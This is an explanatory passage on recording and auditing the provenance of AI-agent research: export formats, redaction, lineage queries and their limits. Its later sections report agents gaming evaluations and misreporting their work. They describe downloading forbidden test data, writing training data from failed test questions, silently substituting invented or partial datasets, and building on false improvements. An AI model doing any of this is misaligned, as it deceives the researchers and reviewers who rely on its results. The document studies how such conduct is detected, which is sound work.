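- the language version and every installed package with its version
- the findings of a reviewing agent

The launch-day version of this page, Anthropic's *Artifacts*, already lists all five, so the panel very probably existed when Brueckner and colleagues ran their test in July. They did not look inside the application, and they acknowledge that their result describes only the exported files.

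The difference matters as soon as someone else receives the work. The Download command takes a single file, so a researcher who downloads a figure and emails it to a colleague sends the picture without its history. Two other commands can export more:

- The script tab offers a download as a script or notebook. By September 2026, this was a zip file that included input and output files, according to the release notes by Anthropic (2026). But the documentation tells users to trust the command log if the two disagree, so the part that is easiest to export is not the authoritative one.
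- "Export session" saves a file for technical support. Another computer can't load it into Claude Science, as Anthropic explains in its advice for people with several computers.

In November 2026, the menu also had an "Export Metadata" command, added after launch, but the page doesn't describe what it saves. A researcher can also copy the project's folder, but a colleague would then have to interpret files designed for the application.

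The internal record can also shrink before anyone exports it. A few hours after a session ends, Claude Science clears any files it hasn't saved as artifacts. If an agent didn't save the training log of run-042 as an artifact, the log could be gone the next morning. Since July 2026, the application can also keep only the latest copy of a very large file that Claude saves repeatedly. Until an update in October, the provenance panel listed fewer of a file's inputs if the code had read many files.

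An easy test is to copy the package to a computer without the application and try to answer a reviewer's questions there.

### Packaging formats

RO-Crate is an open format for packaging research files. A crate is an ordinary folder with one additional file, `ro-crate-metadata.json`, which describes the other files and how they are connected in a form that programs can read. Workflow Run RO-Crate adds rules for describing executions. It has three levels of detail: single program runs, a workflow as a whole, and every step within a workflow. The first level suits agents best because they rarely follow a fixed workflow. An entry for run-042 might look like this (shortened):

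```
{ "@id": "#run-042",
  "@type": "CreateAction",
  "instrument": {"@id": "code/train.py"},
  "object":     [{"@id": "data/reviews.csv"}],
  "result":     [{"@id": "runs/run-042/predictions.csv"}],
  "startTime":  "2026-09-14T10:22:00Z",
  "endTime":    "2026-09-14T10:41:00Z" }
```

Here `object` stands for the inputs and `result` for the outputs, much like the `used` and `wasGeneratedBy` lines in PROV.

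*AIPOCH Open-Science* (2026) describes the .science format, which packs one working session with an agent into a compressed archive. The archive contains the conversation, the versions of each file, the runs that produced them, the reviews, an inventory with checksums, and an RO-Crate description. Another installation of Open-Science can import the session as a read-only history and continue the work in a separate copy.

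| Format | What it contains | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| RO-Crate | Files and a description of them | Sharing any kind of research material |
| Workflow Run RO-Crate | The same, plus what ran, with inputs and outputs | Sharing computations |
| .science | A session's conversation, file versions, runs and reviews | Moving a session to another workspace |
| Agent-Native Research Artifacts | Scientific logic, code, exploration and evidence | Publishing a piece of research |

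The last row follows the brief description in *AIPOCH Open-Science*. This is the only one of the four formats designed for a complete publication. Its place for exploration could hold the attempts that a conventional paper leaves out.

The developers of .science tested it on a small problem in which an agent had to fit a line through five points and calculate a mean. The correct mean was 7, but the first output contained a deliberate error and gave 8. A reviewing agent flagged the error and a corrected version followed. The team then created a third version that nobody reviewed. The plan also mentioned a statistical test that the agent never ran.

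After export and import, the three versions were still separate. The failed review belonged only to the first version, and the third had no review. Keeping reviews tied to versions is useful for agent papers, where an old approval can easily seem to cover a file that has since changed. The statistical test was still recorded as planned but not run. All 146 comparisons for each import matched the original records. But the developers tested the export and import themselves, on one session, and imported the packages into the same installation that had exported them.

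They also prepared an ordinary folder with the conversation, notebooks, file versions, review records and an index. Both the folder and the .science package contained the evidence for all seven questions they had set in advance. A project that can't adopt a special format therefore loses little if it documents its folder well. The main advantage of a shared format is that software can check hundreds of packages without a person working out how each one is organised.

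A standard format can't add links that nobody recorded. In both sessions the developers examined, the table for linking files to their inputs was empty, so a reader had to find the inputs by reading the code. In such a package, Maria's search for every result that depends on the mislabelled reviews would return nothing.

### Why researchers hold back parts of the record

The most obvious obstacle is size. Predictions, logs and configurations usually take up little space, but model weights are large. If the review classifier has 110 million parameters, its weights take up about 440 MB per run. A project that ran a 14-billion-parameter model 150 times and kept all the weights would need 4,200 GB. Assuming a price of two cents per gigabyte per month, storing them would cost about $1,000 a year.

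Large packages are also harder to check. File size was the main reason the number checker skipped 36 of the *Into the Unknown* submissions. A sensible compromise is to keep the hash, configuration, log and predictions of every run, but keep the weights only for runs behind a reported number. Readers could still recalculate every score, though they would have to retrain a discarded model to test it on new data.

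Personal data is harder to deal with because it spreads from data files into logs. According to Anthropic's page on research data, every request from Claude Science to the model includes the conversation so far, with the contents of files Claude has read and the output of its commands, so a complete log of those requests contains the same material. If the agent prints twenty rows of `reviews.csv` to see what the columns mean, those rows remain in the trajectory even if the data file is removed from the package.

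The .science exporter won't leave out a file if an identical copy elsewhere in the package can't safely be removed. Its developers warn that this check can miss partial or altered copies. The safest approach is to keep sensitive data out of the session from the start. Anthropic tells organisations not to use protected health information in Claude Science.

Credentials such as passwords and access keys can get into a log in the same way, for example when an agent prints its settings to debug a failed download. Automatic filters help, but they rely on patterns. When a user sends Anthropic a conversation as safety feedback, the application removes "known credential formats and email addresses". A filter like this can recognise keys that always start with the same letters, but it would probably miss a password such as "blue-kettle-7".

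It is better to give the agent keys that expire and to cancel every key it could reach before publishing the log. Claude Science used to give all the code it ran access to saved credentials. Since September 2026, code gets access only if Claude asks and the user agrees.

Commercial secrecy can leave gaps in the record that the researcher can't fill. For example, Biomni Lab doesn't name the model behind its most powerful setting, and the model may differ between tasks, so a scientist who uses that setting can't report the model version.

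In other cases, the secrecy is temporary, as with the prompts that Nguyen withheld during the competition. In that case, a project can publish a hash of its prompt file with the paper and release the file later, so readers can confirm that it hasn't changed.

Finally, few volunteer reviewers could spare the more than 100 hours that went into reading the logs of the personas and tabular-data projects. Software can check the hashes, recalculate the numbers and count the runs. The reviewer can then trace only a few randomly chosen results back through the trajectory.

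### Hiding contents without hiding the event

Deleting a sensitive step from a log leaves readers unable to tell whether the deletion removed a password or an experiment. It is better to keep the entry and withhold only its contents. *AIPOCH Open-Science* credits Yin and colleagues, whose plan for linking claims to evidence was discussed earlier, with a proposal of this kind, in which an event keeps its identity even when readers can't see its contents.

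Part of the example project's log might then look like this:

| Step | Full log | Published log |
|---|---|---|
| 205 | Listed the files in the data folder | Unchanged |
| 206 | Printed 20 reviews, one with a customer's address | Command unchanged; output withheld (personal data, 3,114 bytes, hash 8c2e…) |
| 207 | Printed the settings of a cloud account, including its key | Command unchanged; output withheld (credential, 912 bytes, hash 51d7…) |
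| 208 | Changed the batch size in `reviews.yaml` | Unchanged |

The step numbers have no gap, and a reader can see when each step took place, which tool the agent used, and why the project withheld the output. If an editor later gets permission to see the original text of step 206, they can hash it and compare the result with 8c2e….

An ordinary hash can reveal a short text. Suppose the withheld output is a six-digit patient number. A laptop can hash all million possibilities in about a second and find the one that matches. To prevent this, the recorder adds a long random value, called a salt, to the text before hashing it. The project gives the salt only to people who may see the original. The recorder has to add the salt when it first writes the entry, because replacing a hash later would break a hash chain.

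The .science format similarly lists any whole file that a researcher leaves out and records that its contents are missing on purpose. In the developers' test, they could leave out an unused note but not the data table behind the calculation, because the application had marked the table as required evidence.

For the public version of their test material, the developers also replaced each technical identifier with a consistent alias, which preserved the links between records. Editing the files changed their hashes, so the developers calculated new ones for the public copies, published a record of the changes, and kept the originals.

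Redaction can also hide information unrelated to privacy. An agent or researcher could label an embarrassing result "personal data", and a reader of the published log would not know. An editor could ask to see a random sample of the withheld entries. If 10 of 100 withheld entries are falsely labeled, a sample of five has a 42% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of twenty has a 90% chance.

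### Asking for the record before the work starts

Many of these files can't be created later. Nobody can recover the unsaved log of a crashed run or the exact library versions on a rented machine that no longer exists. When the editor of *Molecular Brain* asked for raw data only after submission, he seldom got enough of it. A conference that wants run lists and trajectories should therefore say so in its call for papers, months before the deadline.

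The requirements could be short. Ding and colleagues propose a reporting checklist that links each disclosure to the type of failure it helps reveal and gives the minimum evidence a reviewer should accept. The submission form could automatically check that the run list exists, the hashes match and every number in the main tables has a source.

Readers need different levels of access. The code, run list, predictions and redacted trajectory can be public, while reviewers see confidential data under an agreement. The researcher's institution can keep the full log, ideally in a copy that the researcher can't edit. Some institutions on Anthropic's Enterprise plans can already do this with Claude Science, by obtaining read-only transcripts of their members' sessions and keeping them for six years by default. The feature is in beta and misses some sessions, including all those at organisations that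 have turned on Anthropic's compliance settings for US health-privacy law.

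## Which errors does a complete record expose, and which does it miss?

If the example project has a full and truthful record of every run, every file's hash and every link between them, someone looking for errors can query the record instead of reading it from start to finish. Comparing hashes will reveal a figure made before a bug fix, but a program with a wrong formula leaves the same kind of record as a program with the right one.

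| Error | Query that reveals it | Can a machine run it? |
|---|---|---|
| A figure or number predates a correction | Has any file behind it changed since? | Yes |
| Training and test data share rows | Does any row's hash occur in both? | Yes, for exact copies |
| The agent tested on a subset or on invented data | Does the test file's hash match the benchmark's? | Yes |
| The agent wrote training examples after reading test questions | What did the agent read before it wrote the training file? | Partly: someone has to compare the contents |
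| Later work builds on a false improvement | Did the run beat the earlier best, and which runs started from it? | Yes, if every score and parent link is in the record |
| A number belongs to another run or metric | Does the cited run have this value for this quantity? | Partly |
| The paper reports the best of many runs | How many runs share this code and configuration? | Yes |
| A formula is wrong | None | No |
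| The metric doesn't measure what the paper claims | None | No |
| The downloaded data already contains a leak | None, unless someone suspects a particular leak | No |
| The conclusion goes beyond the results | None | No |

A "no" in the last column means no lineage query finds the error. A person or a language model may still notice it by reading the code or the paper.

### Results that are older than the correction

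Suppose the agent plots accuracy against review length on Monday. On Tuesday it finds that `plot.py` counted characters instead of words, fixes the program and remakes the figure. Brueckner and colleagues built a hash comparison into K-Dense BYOK, with the labels "current", "stale" and "unverified". It would flag any notebook entry that still cites Monday's figure.

If an agent fixes `plot.py` but forgets to remake the figure, the outdated figure is harder to notice. Its hash still matches its record, so checking the figure alone finds nothing wrong. The query has to compare the version of `plot.py` that produced the figure with the version now in the project.

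Rosen and Rosen (2026), in *From Agent Loops to Deterministic Graphs*, propose to make this comparison before every step, so that the links decide what runs instead of only describing it afterwards. They call this execution lineage. Each step has an identity

k = h(σ, x, identities of the steps directly before it)

where σ is the specification of the step, such as its program and settings, x is a hash of its inputs, and h is a hash function. If a step has the same identity as a saved execution, the software restores the saved output. If the identity is new, the step runs again, and every step that depends on it gets a new identity too. In the example project, this would have the following effects:

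| Change | What runs again |
|---|---|
| The agent fixes `plot.py` | The figure |
| Maria corrects a label in `reviews.csv` | The three training runs, the average and the figure |
| Maria adds a file of hotel reviews | None of these steps |

Even a trivial edit triggers new runs. If the agent adds a comment to `train.py`, the three runs get new identities and train again. This uses 57 minutes of GPU time and should change nothing important.

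Rosen and Rosen tested their system on a policy memo about expanding medical appointments by video or phone. In one test, they changed material about recruiting staff, which the memo didn't depend on. Their system left the memo untouched in all three attempts. An ordinary agent loop, given the old memo and the current sources, rewrote the memo every time and added irrelevant recruiting material in two of three attempts. When they also told the loop what had changed, it added irrelevant recruiting material in all three.

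The other test added a budget limit to a document halfway along the chain. Every system's final memo respected the limit, but only execution lineage kept the intermediate documents consistent with it. Execution lineage took 74 seconds, compared with 31 to 39 for the loops.

The evidence is thin because it comes from two tasks, three repeats and one model, and Rosen and Rosen, who work for the company ThruWire, were testing their own design. The loops had no dependency graph, so the comparison shows that having one helps, but not that it is the only solution.

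The graph also has to be complete. In the example project, the graph is missing a link from run-035, the run used to choose the learning rate, to runs 041 to 043. If Maria corrected the labels, all three runs would train again on the corrected labels, but with a learning rate chosen using the wrong ones.

### Test data that finds its way into training

A useful query for this error has to compare rows, for example by hashing each review and looking for hashes that occur in both the training and test sets. A query for files used in both training and testing would flag every run in the example project, because `reviews.csv` contains both sets. Those runs are fine as long as they train on rows 1 to 9,000 and test on the rest. Hashing rows still misses copies of a review that differ by a comma, because their hashes are different.

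Test data can also influence training even when the two sets share no rows. If the agent builds the classifier's vocabulary from all 10,000 reviews before splitting them, the model has information about words that occur only in the test reviews. This error is in the code, so a program can search for it there. *Data Leakage in Notebooks* (Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues, 2022) presents a way to detect such cases without running the code. *LeakageDetector 2.0* (2025) adds similar checks to a code editor, including for notebooks, and suggests corrections.

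Another approach is to record how each table changes during preprocessing. *Supporting Better Insights of Data Science Pipelines with Fine-grained Provenance* (2023) does this by comparing the tables before and after each step. The tracking stops when training begins, so it can't link a prediction to the training rows that influenced it.

Agents can also download the test data. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that saves a checkpoint of its code, data and reports at every step. Separate "audit agents" answer questions about this record. In one project, the system worked alone on predicting how mutations affect proteins, with instructions not to download the test data. An audit agent traced some of the stored predictions to a download of that data and identified the round in which it happened. The team restored the checkpoint from the end of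 round 5, blocked the relevant web addresses and continued from there. Later audits found no further access. Without the checkpoint, the team would probably have had to start again or guess which results were unaffected.

Some agents use the test in a way that comparing files would not reveal. In *Open-Endedness Bench*, Shi, Ji and colleagues (2026) analysed the logs of agents that had ten hours to improve a small language model. Some agents ran the test, read the questions the model had failed, wrote training examples that covered them and ran the test again. The resulting training file has a different hash from the test file and may share no rows with it. The log shows the order of events, but judgement is needed to decide whether the new examples imitate the test questions. Shi and colleagues use a language model for this, and a program checks that every passage the model quotes is in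 the log.

The auditors of the benchmark that produced these runs had found cheating in 11 of 90. Shi and colleagues' method flagged 10 of those 11. It flagged 23 runs in total, partly because it also covers violations such as choosing a seed by its score.

An agent can also replace the data without reporting it. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) gave two research systems an invented classification task. In some runs they flipped 30% of the test labels, so a properly working model should have reached at most about 70% accuracy. One run reported 71%, and its code used only part of the data. In another run, the system made up its own dataset and wrote in its log that this was faster. Neither system's paper mentioned the change. If the record contains the hash of the test file the run used, comparing it with the hash of the supplied file exposes both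 cases.

### Improvements that were not real

An agent's later experiments often start from its earlier ones, so a mistake can spread. Shi and colleagues measured how often agents build on improvements that never happened. They scored 119 existing runs on 12 tasks, but could check claimed improvements only in the 16 runs for which the benchmarks had logged the real result of every experiment. In six of these runs, agents tried to train a small language model faster than the existing record (the speedrun), and in ten they tried to improve chip designs (Chip-Bench). The table shows how often an experiment beat the best earlier result in its run, and how often a later experiment built on it.

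| The agent's verdict | Really improved: speedrun | Really improved: Chip-Bench | Built on later: speedrun | Built on later: Chip-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement | 16% | 29% | 91% | 52% |
| No improvement | 1% | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| No verdict | 3% | 31% | 33% | 51% |

In the speedrun, experiments that the agents called improvements were much more likely to be real improvements than the others. But most of these claims were still false, and the agents built on nearly all of them. Of 324 follow-up experiments, 194 started from a false improvement. On Chip-Bench, an experiment that the agent called an improvement was no more likely to be one than an experiment it hadn't commented on.

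In the speedrun, noise explains much of this. Rerunning the same configuration changed the loss by more than most configuration changes did, so an agent that runs each idea once will see many improvements that are only luck. Some of the 16% that really beat the earlier best may have been lucky too.

These percentages come from 460 experiments in only 16 runs, so they could differ for other tasks. The check also works only if agents state their verdicts. On Chip-Bench, only 24% of experiments ended in a verdict that the agent didn't later withdraw.

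In the example project, suppose run-055 reads 512 tokens of each review instead of 256 and scores 84.9% on one seed. The agent notes an improvement over 84.2% and uses 512 tokens in the next twenty runs. With a standard deviation of 0.56 points, an unchanged classifier would score that high roughly one time in ten. A program could flag the claim because it is based on a single run and the gain is small compared with the usual variation. A forward query from run-055 would list the twenty runs, and repeating run-055 with five more seeds would take about an hour and a half.

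If the improvement turns out to be false, the scores of the twenty later runs may still be correct. But the agent's explanation of them would be wrong, and all twenty may have used a setting that only makes training slower.

A tool's summary of its record can add to the problem. In K-Dense BYOK, the notebook displays a hypothesis as supported or refuted according to the latest observation that supports or refutes it. One lucky run after three failures would therefore change the display to "supported", although the failures remain in the notebook.

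### Errors that leave a clean record

The agent's script uses the wrong formula for the standard error of the 84.2%, which estimates how far the mean of three runs is likely to be from the true average. The script should divide the standard deviation by the square root of the number of runs, 0.56 ÷ √3, which gives 0.32 points. Instead, it divides by 3 and gets 0.19. If a rival method has a known average of 83.8%, the gap of 0.4 points is more than two standard errors according to the script, but only about 1.2 with the right formula. Many readers would take a gap of more than two standard errors as a real difference and a gap of 1.2 as noise.

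The script runs without an error, its inputs are the right three runs, and repeating it gives 0.19 again. The record only helps a reader find the line of code.

Language models can find some of these errors by reading. For *YouRA* (2026), people checked a sample of the errors that an automated reviewer had flagged in papers by three research systems, and confirmed 15 of the 21 mathematical errors in the sample. The sample doesn't show how many errors the reviewer missed.

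A complete record may not expose a metric that doesn't measure the claim. Suppose 840 of the 1,000 test reviews are positive. A program that always answers "positive" would score 84.0%, so a classifier that scores 84.2% may have learned very little. The 84.2% is correct and traces to three real runs. The record also contains the labels, so a reader can quickly count them, but only if they think to do so.

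A complete record can also miss errors in physical measurements. Ding and colleagues mention A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that synthesised dozens of inorganic compounds. Critics later questioned its identification of the materials. A perfect log of every reaction and measurement wouldn't have shown whether the measurement could tell one material from another.

A complete record can miss a leak in downloaded data, because its history of `reviews.csv` begins when the agent downloads the file. Suppose the shop that published the reviews had added the customer's rating to the end of each text, as in "Broke after a week. 1/5". The classifier could learn to read the rating and ignore the review, and its accuracy would then collapse on reviews without ratings. The record would still show different training and test rows and the same hash, b81f…, everywhere.

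Pretrained models have the same weakness. If the classifier starts from a downloaded language model, the test reviews may have been in that model's training text, but the lineage contains only the hash of the model's weights. Luo and colleagues considered this kind of contamination almost inevitable with existing datasets, so they created their own task.

A complete record can miss a conclusion that goes further than the data support. In one project that Queen and colleagues describe, an economist used DiscoveryAgent to study home insurance in Florida. The median annual premium rose from $1,400 in 2018 to $2,200 in 2023, and anyone can trace both numbers to public survey data. The agent kept trying to draw causal conclusions from such data, and the economist had to correct it between rounds. Major hurricanes hit Florida in those years, but insurers also lost money to lawsuits, paid more for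 their own insurance and in some cases went bankrupt. The published analysis doesn't attribute the increase to any one of these. If it had blamed the hurricanes, it would have cited the same files and passed the same checks.

Shi and colleagues try to catch such sentences by having a language model judge whether a belief goes beyond what the results showed, for instance by adding a cause or a general rule. The model is judging meaning, and it can flag a belief that the results support or miss one that they don't.

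### Steps outside the harness

The discussion so far has assumed a complete record. An agent can make the record incomplete by doing part of the work where the harness doesn't record it, such as on a rented machine. For example, Shi and colleagues missed one cheating run because the script that produced its training data was never recorded.

Some steps taken outside the record leave a file behind. If `extra_reviews.csv` appears in the project folder at 14:05 and no recorded step wrote it, a program can include it in a list of files with no recorded producer, which someone can then review. Some of these files will be harmless, since downloaded data may also have no recorded producer and a researcher may have copied a file in by hand.

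A complete record misses any step that leaves no file. Maria might try a few learning rates on her laptop and tell the agent in a message that 0.0003 works well. The log then contains her advice but not the runs behind it. If she tested the learning rates on rows 9,001 to 10,000, she has tuned the classifier on the test data, and the complete record of the agent's work does not show this.

Preventing outside steps is therefore safer than looking for them later. When Queen and colleagues resumed their protein project, they blocked web addresses and isolated the system's files. This works for the agent, but people are harder to confine. A project can ask everyone to run experiments through the same launcher, but it has to rely on them to do it.

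### Does a tidy record make people too trusting?

Matching hashes, a full run list and a link behind every number do not show that the science is good, though a reader may take them that way. According to *AutoResearch AI* (2026), failures in automated research often stay hidden once they are part of a workflow that looks coherent. A well-organised record could make this worse, because it looks like the result of careful work even if software produced it automatically. The developers of K-Dense BYOK acknowledge that their record makes the work checkable, not correct.

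The main counterargument is that a record makes errors easier to find. Queen and colleagues took 50 claims from a DiscoveryAgent project and falsified 25 of them to make the results look better. They asked an AI auditor to find the false ones and scored it with F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed errors and false alarms. The auditor scored 0.965 with the full record and 0.268 with the report alone.

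They also gave eight people an hour to find planted errors in a paper written from another project's record. Four had the paper and its code, and the other four also had the record and an audit agent. The first group reported 21 problems, one of which matched a planted error. The second group reported 33, and 14 of them matched. The unmatched reports weren't necessarily false alarms, because the paper may have had other faults.

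Luo and colleagues found a similar but smaller effect with automated reviewers. From the paper alone, the reviewers correctly judged whether a project had a serious flaw in 51% of cases, about as well as guessing. With logs and code, they were correct in 74%. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026), from the same team, reports newer figures of 53.7% without logs and code and 81.5% with them.

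These experiments support the reply, but mostly for errors that contradict the record. Queen and colleagues planted claims that disagreed with the logs or code, and they note that their test doesn't measure scientific correctness. If a paper accurately described a wrong formula used in the code, the record wouldn't contradict it. Their second group also had an AI assistant that the first group lacked, so the record may explain only part of the difference between the groups. Neither team measured whether a good record makes readers less critical of a flawed study.

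The organisation of the record also matters, because few people will find errors in an untidy record, even though they may not be inclined to trust it. In a project by an ordinary coding agent, Queen and colleagues removed from the report a warning that the agent had used the same data to choose its model and to evaluate it. All three auditors missed this reuse, although the evidence was in the files, spread over several experiments. Rasheed and colleagues describe evaluators who spent hours reading code and logs to work out what The AI Scientist had really optimised in a paper about energy efficiency, which took nearly as much effort as doing the research.

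Much of the unearned trust could come from how a journal or conference presents its checks. Readers could easily mistake a "record verified" badge on the 84.2% paper for approval of its results. A short list would be clearer: "All hashes match. Training and test data share no identical rows. All 10 runs of the longer-text variant are listed. Nobody has checked the formulas or the source of the reviews."
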